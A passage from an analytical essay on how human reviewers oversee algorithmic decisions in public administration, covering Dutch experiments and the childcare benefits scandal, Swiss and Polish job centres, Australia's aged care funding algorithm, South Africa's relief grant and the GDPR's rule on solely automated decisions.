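| Source of the score | March 2020, Dutch surname | March 2020, Moroccan surname | Civil servants 2021, Dutch surname | Civil servants 2021, Moroccan surname |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 10.6 | 11.6 | 5.9 | 2.7 |
| Human experts | 6.2 | 12.9 | 10.7 | 7.1 |
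| Both together | 8.6 | 12.3 | 8.3 | 5.0 |

In March 2020, respondents were more likely to follow a low score when it belonged to a teacher with a Moroccan surname. The gap, 12.3 against 8.6 per cent, is about 14 people out of 383. It is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which looks for an effect in the predicted direction alone (p = 0.042). The researchers had registered their prediction in advance, which justifies that test, but the usual two-sided test gives p = 0.083. The gap also shrank and lost its significance when they left out people who had not read the task properly. However, surveys often miss discrimination because respondents know which answer looks bad, so the effect may be larger outside the survey.

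Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had expected the bias to be stronger with an algorithm, because a seemingly neutral number might make people feel free to act on their prejudices. Instead, almost all of the gap came from respondents who believed that human experts had set the score. Among those who believed an algorithm had set it, the gap was one percentage point. The difference between the two groups may be due to chance, and the researchers conclude that selective adherence occurs with both sources. A more cautious conclusion is that the experiment found some bias in how people use advice, but very little evidence about algorithmic advice in particular.

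### The childcare benefits scandal

While the researchers were preparing to repeat the test with civil servants, a scandal over very similar decisions brought down the Dutch government. To find doubtful claims for childcare allowance, the tax authority used a self-learning risk model that scored parents' applications and took nationality into account. Officials then checked the high-scoring claims by hand and could ask the parents for further documents, so these cases had a human in the loop.

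An official who opened one of these files knew that the model had selected it but not why, so she could not tell whether the reason was a good one, such as an implausible number of hours, or a bad one, such as a foreign passport. She could only look for something wrong in the paperwork, and a year of contracts, invoices and bank statements often contains a gap.

The size of the penalty for a gap depended on the interpretation of the statute, not on the model. Under the all-or-nothing reading that Smuha recounts, a parent who received 10,000 euros in a year, had to contribute 1,000 euros of her own and could prove only 800 owed the state the full 10,000 euros. An official who noticed the missing 200 euros therefore did more harm than one who overlooked it. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, upheld this reading for years, so an appeal could not reduce the penalty.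 In October 2019 the court reversed its case law and held that the authority could set a proportionate repayment and had to weigh the consequences for the parent.

Accurate review could also pass on the model's discrimination. Suppose that 10 per cent of parents have a gap in their papers, whatever their nationality, and that the model sends 30 per cent of foreign nationals to an official but only 5 per cent of other parents. If officials find every gap in the files they see, 3 per cent of the foreign nationals lose a year's allowance, compared with 0.5 per cent of the others. Although every finding is correct and the officials treat all files alike, foreign nationals are six times as likely to face the debt, and a reviewer who sees only the selected files cannot notice this.

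The Dutch data protection authority found that both the automated selection and the officials' individual investigations were discriminatory. Parents could also be investigated without being selected by the model, because a fraud team pursued whole groups of parents who used the same suspect childminding agencies. Tens of thousands of families suffered, many of them of Moroccan, Turkish or Dutch Antillean origin. Some had to repay tens of thousands of euros, and there were reports of bankruptcies, mental illness and broken families. A parliamentary committee published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the government resigned in mid-January 2021.

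Alon-Barkat and Busuioc treat the scandal as an illustration of selective adherence, since the model's recommendations matched a stereotype and officials were unlikely to override them. That may be right, but the outcome would be the same if officials accepted nearly every flag because they were given no reasons they could test and had a strict rule to apply. Selective adherence would mean that, when the evidence was equal, they dropped a larger share of the flags on Dutch nationals than of those on other people.

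### Civil servants a few weeks later

The survey of civil servants ran from 2 to 22 February 2021, weeks after the resignation. A government-owned panel was used to invite 3,294 people, and 1,345 took part. Their average age was 55, and fewer than three in ten were women. All of them saw the starkest version of the task, in which the teacher with the lowest score had the most favourable written evaluation.

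When the score came from human experts, 8.6 per cent of the civil servants followed it, compared with 4.8 per cent when it came from an algorithm. This time the difference was unlikely to be due to chance. The effect of the surname also reversed, with civil servants less likely to drop the teacher with a Moroccan surname (5.0 per cent) than the one with a Dutch surname (8.3 per cent), whether the score came from experts or an algorithm.

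The researchers believe that these answers were a sincere reaction to the scandal. About 63 per cent of the participants said they knew of public bodies using algorithms, and about a third of the sample named the childcare case when asked for an example. Among the 498 who knew of no such use, the algorithm's disadvantage was smaller (6.9 against 8.8 per cent) and no longer statistically significant. This is only weak evidence for the explanation, because the subgroup is small and its members may differ from the rest in other ways. It also concerns only distrust of the algorithm, not the reversed effect of the surname.

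Alon-Barkat and Busuioc concede that some civil servants may simply have wanted to look fair, especially to a panel linked to their employer. They doubt that professional training explains the result, because other research has found discrimination among highly educated officials too. If the scandal did change behaviour, we cannot know from the experiment how long the change lasted. Either way, we cannot infer from the survey how civil servants use scores in ordinary times.

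### Forecasts for Swiss caseworkers

In *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, Arni and Körtner (2026) analyse an experiment in the Swiss canton of Fribourg, using data from October 2013 to February 2014. The participants were real caseworkers and job seekers, whereas survey respondents risk nothing by ignoring a score. A statistical model predicted how long each newly registered person would remain unemployed, and the canton hoped that caseworkers would use the predictions to identify people at risk of long unemployment and support them early.

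At the first meeting, the caseworker recorded her impressions of the job seeker, such as motivation and the quality of applications. The software combined these with official records to produce a forecast. The caseworker first entered her own estimate. She then saw the forecast in a randomly chosen half of her cases. The final sample had 3,183 job seekers and 86 caseworkers. Each caseworker had some cases with a forecast and some without, so differences between caseworkers cannot explain the results.

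The forecasts of how long job seekers would stay unemployed were off by 58 to 93 days on average, depending on the version of the model, when the typical forecast was around 155 days. Caseworkers still adjusted their expectations in response. They gave extra attention to job seekers with short forecasts, who already had good prospects, and not to those at risk of long unemployment. They were more likely to invite the job seekers with short forecasts to a second meeting within a month. Those job seekers lowered the wage they were willing to accept and left unemployment sooner, without earning less afterwards. The effect was largest when the caseworker had also expected a short spell of unemployment.

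Arni and Körtner propose that caseworkers were protecting their reputations. Swiss job centres receive performance ratings, and supervisors discuss individual results with staff. Without a forecast, a caseworker can blame a long spell of unemployment on a difficult case. Once a forecast of 60 days is on file, a spell of 150 days looks like her failure. On this account, she works hardest when the forecast is demanding but attainable. A preference for easy cases, which give quick successes, is a less likely explanation, because caseworkers who saw no forecast did not put more effort into people they expected to find work soon.

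This explanation fits the results well, but it remains an inference, because the experiment varied whether caseworkers saw a forecast but not what their supervisors could see. The main finding holds even if the explanation is wrong. Better information changed officials' beliefs, which shifted their effort in a direction nobody had planned.

### Overrides in Polish job centres

The Fribourg forecast did not propose a decision, so there was nothing to override. The software in Poland's job centres did propose one. From 2014 to 2019 it sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined their duties and the help they could get. Profile II gave access to the widest range of services, including training and subsidised jobs. People in profile III, about a third of the unemployed, had no right to any regular programme, and the special programmes meant for them hardly existed in practice.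 Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025) point out in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* that the system was a simple set of fixed rules, although some writers have taken it for artificial intelligence.

A caseworker interviewed the job seeker and chose answers from lists. The software combined these answers with data already on file, and each of 24 questions counted toward a total score. The software then proposed a profile, which the caseworker could accept without explanation or change with a written justification.

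Caseworkers in Polish job centres corrected fewer than 4 per cent of profiles. An early count found just under 1 in 100, according to *Poland* by AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that studies automated decisions. AlgorithmWatch explains that staff mostly lacked the time to consider each case and feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned their choice. In the government's evaluation, 44 per cent of job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted it changed.

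The low figure also leaves out much of what caseworkers did. They supplied 16 of the 24 answers, so a caseworker who thought a client belonged in profile II could pick answers that led there. She would then accept the software's proposal, and the record would show agreement. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur report that some caseworkers steered results in this way. Practice also varied between offices. HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018) describes clerks who let the computer decide, clerks who treated the profile as one part of a wider diagnosis, and clerks who adjusted it to what the unemployed person wanted.

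There is strong evidence that the profiles were not good, so agreement between staff and software is not reassuring. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, found that the system relied on unreliable data and a misapplied psychological model, and that its makers had fitted the formula to their prior assumptions. The law required the profile to suit the person's needs, but the ministry tuned the scoring to put 60 per cent of people in profile II and 20 per cent in each of the others, and later quietly changed the targets to 70 and 15 per cent. The questionnaire also treated a willingness to work without a contract, which Polish labour law forbids, as a sign of the right attitude. Caseworkers could override an individual client's profile but could not correct the scoring.

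The law gave job seekers no right to challenge a wrong profile or to learn how the software had reached it, although many complained under general administrative law. The scoring rules became public only after Panoptykon, a digital rights group, went to court. In 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that the government should have regulated the data by statute instead of ministerial order, and profiling ended the following year. The ruling did not address errors in the scoring.

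### What an override rate can show

The override rate combines overrides that correct an error with those that create one. It equals *er* + (1 − *e*)*f*, where *e* is the share of wrong outputs, *r* the catch rate and *f* the false correction rate. Many combinations of the three give the same total, so a low override rate alone cannot show that the software works well, as agencies sometimes claim, or that reviewers are inattentive, as critics claim.

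Three invented offices, each handling 10,000 cases a year, all have an override rate of 4 per cent.

| | Office A | Office B | Office C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs from the software | 400 | 4,000 | 400 |
| Overrides | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Errors that overrides correct | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| Right outputs that overrides make wrong | 0 | 0 | 400 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 0 | 3,600 | 800 |

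Offices A, B and C would all report the same override rate, although reviewers in A are excellent, those in B miss nine errors in ten, and those in C make decisions worse. A rise in the rate would be just as ambiguous, since it could mean that the software had got worse, that reviewers were more alert, or that they were acting more confidently on their prejudices.

An override rate does set a ceiling. Reviewers who change 4 per cent of outputs cannot have corrected more than 4 per cent, so if the software is wrong more often than that, some errors must survive. The Polish figures allow a rough test. The ministry estimated that its change to the formula would affect the profiles of more than 10 per cent of the unemployed, although nothing about these people had changed. If each person had one suitable profile, everyone whom the change moved was in the wrong one either before or after it. The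 error rates of the two versions must then add up to more than 10 per cent, so at least one version misplaced more than 5 per cent of people. Caseworkers openly corrected fewer than 4 per cent. Even if every correction was right, some errors got past them, unless the steering of answers made up the difference. (The argument fails if two profiles could suit the same person equally well, but that is hard to believe of profiles II and III, given how much less profile III offered.)

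Finding out more requires knowing the right answer, or at least what the reviewer thought before she saw the software's output. The Swiss experiment asked caseworkers for their own estimates first. Polish job centres recorded neither the right answer nor the caseworker's initial view, so an outsider cannot tell whether a caseworker who accepted profile III agreed with it, had no opinion or silently disagreed.

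### Seeing an error and acting on it

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, used interviews, documents and statistics to study why Polish caseworkers rarely overrode the software although they were critical of it. They found that the reluctance depended on policy and on how each office operated, and that staff worked around the software without openly correcting it. Many of these caseworkers seem to have kept their doubts off the record, so automation bias does not describe their behaviour well.

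The catch rate is *d* × *a*, where *d* is the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer recognises as wrong and *a* is the share of those that she then changes. In a hypothetical agency, caseworkers recognise half of the wrong outputs but change only a tenth of the ones they recognise, so they catch 5 per cent. A training course that raised *d* to 80 per cent would raise the catch rate to 8 per cent. If the agency instead dropped the requirement to justify a disagreement, and *a* rose to 60 per cent while *d* stayed the same, the catch rate would be 30 per cent. An agency should therefore find out whether *d* or *a* is low before it pays for a remedy.

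In the Dutch surveys, a respondent who doubted the score could choose another teacher without consequences, and no supervisor would ask her about it. The experiments therefore measured how people weigh advice, but not whether they dare to reject it. In the tax authority, by contrast, an official who didn't know the reasons for a flag could rarely recognise a bad one, and the repayment rule left her little room to act on her doubts. The Australian officials who cancelled job seekers' payments could see that a penalty was harsh, but the software had no step at which they could withhold it.

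Blame strongly influences *a*. Arni and Körtner cite research by Albright (2023) on bail decisions, in which judges followed an algorithm's recommendation because it shielded them from criticism if the defendant reoffended. Polish caseworkers were in a similar position because they had to explain changing a profile but not accepting it. In Fribourg, according to Arni and Körtner, the forecast instead exposed caseworkers to blame. The effects differed because the judges received a recommended action they could hide behind, while the Fribourg caseworkers received a prediction that anyone could later compare with the result, so an agency's choice between these designs affects what its staff fear.

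The Polish workarounds show that a reviewer can influence a result without overriding it. A caseworker who enters a more favourable answer may help her client, but she also makes the client's record false. The ministry would see staff and system agreeing in its figures and have less reason to repair the formula for everyone else. Not every caseworker did this, so whether a client got help depended partly on luck.

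### Why the findings differ

Differences in what information reviewers had besides the advice explain much of the disagreement between these studies. Dutch respondents saw a written evaluation on the same screen as the score that plainly contradicted it, and most followed the evaluation. The tax official had a flag and many documents, but none of them showed whether the flag was justified. Polish caseworkers had the best independent evidence because they had just talked to the person. But before the software would give a result, they had to reduce what they had heard to fixed answers, such as one of 22 options for the main obstacle to finding work.

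Respondents in the surveys made one choice and could take their time. The researchers excluded citizens who finished the questionnaire in under three minutes. Polish caseworkers, by contrast, mostly lacked the time for a detailed look. Checking also takes an official effort every time but benefits her only when the software is wrong. An agency that gives its reviewers two minutes per file should not be reassured by an experiment in which people had no other cases waiting.

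The effect of expertise is less clear. Civil servants followed the algorithm less than citizens did, but the scandal had happened in the meantime, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of their training. The Swiss caseworkers were experts in their own field, and the forecasts still influenced them, most of all when the forecasts agreed with what they already thought. Experts may also know their subject without understanding the tool. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises a two-year study of a child welfare agency whose caseworkers were legally obliged to use algorithms, for instance to choose foster carers and assess a child's mental health needs, but had no statistical training. More training in social work would not have helped them judge the output. They relied heavily on the tools and found them frustrating, partly because the algorithms ignored the agency's constraints.

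The tasks also differ. Choosing which of three teachers to drop is a single comparison. Sorting a client into a profile determines what help the office can offer her, while deciding how soon to see her again is a matter of effort, with no right or wrong answer in the file. There is no reason to expect people to defer to algorithmic advice at the same rate in all of these tasks. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, argues that research has concentrated on the limits of human thinking and neglected the setting. In the Polish case, she groups the influences on oversight into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. On this view, a law that merely requires a human reviewer leaves most of what affects oversight unsettled, and critics such as Green (2022), who want agencies to prove that their oversight works, have a good case.

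All the systems described here gave people a number or a category. A language model that drafts a refusal also gives reasons in fluent prose, and an official may find it harder to separate the evidence from the advice when both are in the same text. The Dutch respondents were willing to ignore a bare score, but they might not resist a well-written paragraph.

Reliance on algorithmic advice may also grow or fade with use. In Kentucky, the effect of the scores on releases faded as judges got used to them. In aviation and medicine, long experience with reliable equipment seems to have made people trust it more, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc warn that the same could happen in public offices as officials get used to algorithms that are usually right. Because their own respondents made one decision each and never learned whether it was a good one, they call for experiments in which people work with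 the same system repeatedly, to see whether trust builds up over time.

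## Reviewers unable to correct the result: aged care in Australia and relief grants in South Africa

Polish caseworkers could change a job seeker's profile if they wrote a justification, though few did. Since 1 November 2025, the people who assess older Australians for government-funded help at home have had to interview each person, enter the answers in a rule-based program and accept the funding level it calculates. In South Africa, a government agency used rule-based database and bank checks to decide who received a small monthly grant, and people it refused could appeal but could not submit new evidence.

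### From an interview to a funding level

Support at Home, which began on the same day, pays for services such as nursing, house cleaning and help with showering. It has eight ongoing funding levels, which at the start ranged from about $10,700 a year for level 1 to about $78,100 for level 8. Each person also receives a priority category, which affects how long they wait for the money.

Assessors work for organisations contracted by the health department. They fill in the Integrated Assessment Tool, a digital questionnaire with up to 11 clinical tests, for example of memory or mobility. One algorithm then calculates the funding level and another the priority category, and an official called an assessment delegate issues the formal decision. The assessor still helps prepare the support plan and approve certain services, but only within the limits of the calculated result, as Social Mag's *Aide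 à domicile* explains.

Internal papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law describe three layers in the funding algorithm. It classifies what the person can do for herself, then how well she is already getting the help she needs, and finally "compounding factors" that make her care more complex than that of people with similar abilities. The Aged Care Rules 2025 set out the first two layers but not the third, which consists of regression equations (formulas whose weights statisticians fit to data). The national audit office (ANAO) describes the algorithm as rules-based in *Aged Care Single Assessment System*, and the same answers should always produce the same funding level.

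In an invented case, Leo Marsh has motor neurone disease, which progressively destroys the nerves that control movement. At his interview he can still dress and feed himself, slowly, and the program puts him at level 3, worth about $22,000 a year. The assessor, who has seen the disease before, expects him to need help with every meal within months and would choose level 5, worth about $39,700. She cannot give him level 5, but she can record his answers carefully and tell him how to ask for a review.

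### The end of the override

The department had once left open how much a person would decide. In 2023 it ran a three-month trial of the questionnaire, in which assessors completed 22,002 assessments, and then asked the consulting firm Taylor Fry to review the data. Taylor Fry understood that further testing would determine how much final responsibility a human decision-maker would keep. The firm advised running such a system for a period before letting it affect funding, and said it had not examined whether the system was good enough to replace a person's decision.

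According to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, a Senate hearing learned that the decision to remove overrides was made in the run-up to the 2024–25 budget. Assessors apparently did not know this. HelloCare (2026), a trade site critical of the system, writes that they had expected to be able to apply clinical judgement to the results. Lynda Henderson, a consultant in the working group that helped design the tool, called the finished system a fundamental betrayal of what the group had intended.

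The department's emails show that officials were still working on the guidance less than two weeks before the start. On 19 October 2025 one of them wrote that draft instructions "still run into the authority issue", presumably whether assessors had any legal power to depart from the result. On 31 October the department announced a new edition of the assessment manual. For ongoing home support, assessors had to accept the calculated level. They could override it only to recommend residential care or a short-term pathway, such as restorative or end-of-life care. The department's example of a change they should not make was moving someone from level 3 to level 4, a difference of about $7,700 a year.

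In talking points for calls to the assessment organisations, the department gave consistency as the official reason, explaining that people with similar characteristics and needs should receive the same funding. It also gave the legal reason that section 81-10 of the Rules prescribes the criteria for each level and does not allow a different one. In its prepared answers, the department said assessors could not override the result for First Nations people but should consider culturally appropriate tests. Its answer on whether the calculation took hardship into account described the three layers without mentioning hardship.

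The override function stayed in the software for the permitted cases. An assessor who uses it must enter a reason. The department said it would monitor use and raise departures from the guidance with the organisations, at first in a "supportive and educational" way. The aged care assessors have a step in the software for overriding a result but lack the legal discretion to do so, whereas the Australian officials who cancelled job seekers' payments had legal discretion but no step in the software at which to use it.

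Some errors can still be corrected within the system. If an assessor has wrongly recorded that Leo can climb stairs, the delegate can request a correction within 42 days of the decision. That procedure does not help if every answer is right but the third layer gives too little weight to his disease, a systemic error that would affect everyone who has it.

### Twenty-two thousand assessments

The department usually answered doubts by saying it had built the algorithm on data from more than 22,000 assessments. But Taylor Fry's review found that assessors used many of the clinical tests only when a person met certain criteria. Fewer than 3 per cent of participants took the tests for incontinence or the one for depression, which is at most 660 people per test. Few people took the memory tests until the department reminded assessors of their importance partway through the trial. Low numbers are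 often sensible, since nobody needs to measure the severity of incontinence in someone who does not have it, but they leave limited data on people who do.

*Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire*, an Open Forum article, objects more broadly that each of the 11 tests has its own error rate and that these rates compound when the tool combines them. If a person took five tests, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of a wrong score, the chance of at least one wrong score would be about 23 per cent. However, a wrong score does not always change the funding level, and errors in opposite directions can cancel out. An expert working without the algorithm would also rely on such tests. The article also says that no study has shown how well these combined assessments predict the services people go on to use or how they fare, and this objection is harder to answer.

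The answers also depend on how the interview is done. Egan (2026), in *Clinical staff leaving Single Assessment System jobs as in-person assessments abandoned*, spoke to two experienced former assessors, who described corner cutting, poor training and unrealistic expectations of how many assessments they could do. Interviews were moving to the telephone and online. Two people who left their jobs may not be typical, but assessors were under pressure, with about 113,150 people waiting an average of 53.5 days for an assessment in October 2025. An assessor on the telephone cannot see that the fridge is empty, but the program treats her answers the same as those from a two-hour home visit.

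### Counting the requests for review

An older person who disagrees with the funding level has 28 days from the notice to ask the department in writing to reconsider. A count published by July 2026 listed 834 requests. According to Aged Care Guide, reviewers affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132, while another 215 requests were withdrawn and 102 had no legal standing. The remaining 293 presumably had no outcome yet.

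Reviewers therefore changed 59 per cent of the 224 decisions that they affirmed or changed. As with Michigan's appeals, this figure probably overstates the general error rate, because people who are content with their level, or whose level is too high, do not ask for a review.

Few assessments lead to a request for review. David Batt's *Aged care assessments from humans not AI*, a page by an opposition politician, gives an earlier count of 989 requests in the first five months, to about the end of March 2026, and attributes it to department officials. (The later count of 834 is lower, so the two probably cover different kinds of decision.) Assessors completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25. At that pace, they would complete about 83,000 in five months, so roughly 1.2 per cent led to a request. Even if reviewers had changed 59 per cent of the 989 decisions, they would have corrected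 about 580, or 0.7 per cent of all assessments.

The true error rate could still be much higher than that. Twenty-eight days is a short time for someone who is ill, and some of the 215 may have given up. The reviewers also seem to work under the same Rules as the assessors. If so, they can correct a wrong answer about the stairs, but when all the answers are right, they should reach level 3 again. Decisions that were wrong because of the algorithm would then be counted as affirmed, if they were counted at all.

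Under the previous assessment system there were 170 requests in 2024–25, so the monthly average rose about fourteenfold. Publicity or the change of programme may explain part of the increase. Another plausible cause is that assessors used to settle some disagreements themselves before a decision was made.

### The Ombudsman's investigation

In April 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, announced that he would investigate complaints about the tool. In the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026), the Human Rights and Age Discrimination Commissioners called human oversight, transparency and review essential. MND Australia, a charity for people with Leo's disease, was more cautious, warning in *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) that an inquiry into complaints could miss the main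 problem, the algorithm itself.

Anderson published his report on 26 October. He found that the department had administered the system unreasonably and that assessors had no legal authority to replace a result, even one they considered clinically inappropriate (EconoTimes, *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions*, 2026). He also concluded that the department had misunderstood important parts of its own legal rules and might still misunderstand them (Orange City Life, *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*).

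The department cited trials covering 22,000 assessments in 2023 and more than 200,000 in 2024–25, which had informed changes to the algorithm. Anderson replied that these trials and the consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. After a Senate hearing, critics went further and said that the department had never trialled the algorithm. Both sides have a point, since assessors had tried the questions on a very large scale but nobody had tested the version whose results they would be forbidden to change.

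Anderson called the tool a "technological black box" because the public could not find out how answers turned into results. A year earlier, in the email of 19 October 2025, a department official had written that the algorithm was "not a black box model" and that independent experts could examine it, as the Robodebt Royal Commission had recommended for automated systems. The two statements are compatible, because Leo's daughter cannot check an unpublished regression equation even if an engineer could follow it line by line. The department released information about the funding algorithm on 6 October 2026, less than three weeks before Anderson's report. He welcomed this but did not yet know whether outsiders could use it to reproduce a result. He also found that the department had failed to comply with two of the Royal Commission's recommendations, one on review and explanation and one on a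 body to audit automated decisions.

The contractors also drew criticism. The department had not enforced the quality controls in their contracts or verified that every assessor had the required clinical qualifications, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*. It had also made too little use of complaints to detect faults.

Anderson made ten recommendations. The most important was to change the law so that delegates could substitute their own decision when a result was clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department only "noted" this recommendation. Other recommendations called for clearer information about review, stronger audits and an independent clinical evaluation.

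He asked for that evaluation because his own investigation had not tested whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or how often they were wrong. The fear MND Australia had expressed in April therefore came partly true. Anderson did say that many results were inappropriate, and the complaints give reason to believe him. One family described a mother with a progressive neurological disease who faced a wait of ten to eleven months despite considerable needs. Such complaints show that the system can produce results that look wrong and that the assessor cannot change them, but not how often this happens.

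### Three ways back to a human decision

Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokeswoman on health and aged care, introduced the Aged Care Amendment (Restoring Human Override for Aged Care Needs Assessments) Bill 2026 in the Senate. Twenty-one federal politicians from several parties signed an open letter calling for human oversight. Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's aged care advisory panel, compared the system to Robodebt.

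The government preferred to let assessors escalate cases. Under a procedure announced in July, they could refer erroneous results to the department, but Anderson doubted that this was enough. On 16 October the government announced a stronger review route for exceptional circumstances, which it expects to open in January 2027. It also commissioned an independent review of how the system sets funding and priority, and promised to publish the report in the first half of 2027.

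Under a referral, the department decides instead of the assessor, and the decision takes longer than an override. If assessors disagreed with only 2 per cent of 200,000 results a year, the department would receive 4,000 files, or about 77 a week, and someone like Leo would lose weeks that matter to him. The word "exceptional" also fits systemic error poorly. If the program underestimates everyone whose illness is progressing fast, their cases are ordinary, and an official who accepts only unusual ones may send them all back.

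In November a Senate committee chaired by Penny Allman-Payne of the Greens published an interim report with 19 recommendations. It urged the government to change the law immediately so that clinicians could override the algorithms at the point of assessment, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. The recommendation shows that the law had not yet changed, a year after the override disappeared. Ruston said the committee had confirmed her party's position. Senators from the governing Labor Party reserved their comments for the final report, which is now due in November 2027.

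### A grant decided from bank records

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant began in 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, as a temporary payment of 350 rand a month to working-age adults without other means of support. The government raised it to 370 rand (roughly 20 US dollars) in 2024. Applicants had to receive less than 624 rand a month from other sources. The South African Social Security Agency took applications online only and rechecked eligibility each month. It compared applicants' details with government records, including those on unemployment insurance and student aid, and had banks check whether more than 624 rand had reached their accounts. Officials did not normally interview applicants.

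Suppose an applicant has no earnings, and her brother sends her 700 rand to buy shoes and a school uniform for his son, who lives with her. The bank correctly reports that she received 700 rand, the program correctly finds that this is above the 624 rand limit, and the agency refuses the grant for that month. The mistake is treating the transfer as her income, and a reviewer can't detect it from the bank's answer.

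Nomsa could appeal to an independent tribunal, but the rules did not let her submit new evidence, such as her brother's message explaining what the money was for. The tribunal could review only the information behind the refusal. An appeal limited in this way repeats the first decision, even if the tribunal is independent.

The Institute for Economic Justice, a research organisation, and #PayTheGrants, a campaign group, challenged the regulations in the High Court in Pretoria. On 23 January 2025, in *Institute for Economic Justice v Minister of Social Development*, Judge Leonard Twala ruled largely in their favour. He held that the agency could not require people to apply online, treat any money reaching an account as income, refuse people based on the bank and database checks alone, or exclude new evidence from appeals. He also ordered the government to plan increases in the grant and the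 income limit, because inflation had eroded the value of both.

The government sought leave to appeal. In South Africa an application for leave normally suspends a judgment, so people in Nomsa's position could not rely on the ruling the following month. The government had reason to worry about cost, since millions of people received the grant and any wider definition of need would add to the bill. But limited money justifies a lower income limit or a smaller payment more easily than it justifies refusing to consider evidence that 700 rand was for a child's shoes.

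### Lacking authority and lacking facts

Leo's assessor and the tribunal that hears Nomsa's appeal both leave a wrong result in place. The assessor has met Leo and knows what is likely to happen to him, but she has no authority to act on that knowledge. The tribunal can grant the appeal but lacks the one fact that would justify doing so.

Using the same terms as for the Polish job centres, a reviewer's catch rate is *d* × *a*, where *d* is the share of wrong results she recognises and *a* is the share of those that she changes. The figures in the table are invented.

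| | Recognises (*d*) | Changes (*a*) | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian assessor under the present Rules | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| The same assessor after more training | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| The same assessor with power to override | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| South African tribunal without new evidence | 5% | 90% | 4.5% |
| The same tribunal with wider powers | 5% | 100% | 5% |
| The same tribunal with new evidence | 60% | 90% | 54% |

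Training the assessor or widening the tribunal's powers would cost money and achieve almost nothing. An agency that promises human review can easily spend money on the half of it that already exists, particularly when it describes the reviewer by her qualifications. The Australian department assured assessors that it valued their expertise, with good reason, because the quality of the answers depends on them. But they could use that expertise only before the program calculated the level.

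The person affected can also lack facts. Leo knows his condition better than anyone, but before October 2026 he could not have found out how the third layer had treated it. His daughter might have written to the department that level 3 was too low, but she could not have said which step was wrong. Nomsa, by contrast, could work out at once which transfer had caused her to lose the grant, but the appeal rules made that knowledge useless.

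Assessors who lack the authority to change a result may also change the answers that produce it. An assessor who is not allowed to change Leo's level can still record that he needs help with dressing a few months before he does, much as some Polish caseworkers influenced which profiles their clients received. Nobody knows how many Australian assessors do this, but it would put false answers into the data that the department says it is monitoring to improve the algorithm.

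### What the override would bring back

The department's case for binding results deserves more credit than its opponents usually give it. People who decide claims disagree, sometimes as widely as the two American Social Security judges, and nothing suggests that aged care assessors would naturally be consistent. Families also differ in how well they argue. An assessor who meets Leo with a daughter who is a nurse may find level 5 easy to justify, while a man with the same disease who lives alone and says he is managing may stay at level 3. An override would also allow selective adherence, of which the Dutch experiments found some signs. The Ombudsman's own finding about unchecked qualifications strengthens the department's case, because Parliament would be giving the power to override results to people whose competence the department had not verified.

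Letting assessors change results could also increase spending. They would probably raise levels far more often than they lowered them, because people rarely welcome a smaller budget. If they raised one in twenty of 200,000 results a year by a single level, at an average step of about $9,600, each year's decisions would add up to $96 million to annual spending. Over 106,000 people were already waiting for their approved level of help on 30 June 2026. Where the budget is fixed, a higher level for one person may mean a longer wait for another whom the assessor never meets. The budget may not have been the constraint in the last financial year, when the government spent $1.4 billion less than planned. Sam Rae, the aged care minister, blamed the underspending on providers' lack of capacity, but the providers' association said they had room for 30,000 more people.

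Binding results do not remove all favouritism. The answers still depend on an assessor's judgement, and two assessors may describe the same person differently, so the program makes only the steps after the interview consistent. The 28-day review also favours people who have someone to write the letter for them. A family that would have persuaded the assessor in person can argue in writing instead, while the man who lives alone is no better off. An override recorded with a reason is at least easier to check than a favourable answer, because the department can count how often each organisation uses overrides.

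The Ombudsman's test of clinical inappropriateness would limit the power fairly strictly. His alternative, the older person's best interests, is broad because more care is in almost anyone's interests. Read literally, it would let an assessor raise most levels and would confirm the department's fears. The clinical test would be enough for Leo's case, together with a requirement that the assessor explain why the calculated level does not fit.

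Neither the department nor the Ombudsman has measured how often the program is wrong, so it is unclear whether even a narrow override would reduce errors. The review due in 2027 could measure this by having two independent clinicians assess the same random sample of older people without seeing the calculated levels. If the clinicians disagree with each other as often as with the program, overrides would mostly replace one debatable result with another. If they agree on level 5 for people like Leo while the program keeps returning level 3, the assessor should be able to change the program's result.

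## When the law counts a decision as made by a person: the European rules

In Australia's aged care system, an official formally issues the decision on Leo Marsh's funding, but neither she nor the assessor can change the level the program calculated. Whether a person decided his case is debatable, and in the European Union the answer would have legal consequences. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people extra rights when nobody took a real part in a decision about them. Agencies have an incentive to identify a human decision-maker because doing so frees them from the duties that come with those rights.

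### What "solely" means

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Stopping Ruth Hallam's disability allowance has legal effects. The rule covers fixed calculations as well as statistical models. European data protection authorities give the example of a speeding fine that follows directly from a camera reading.

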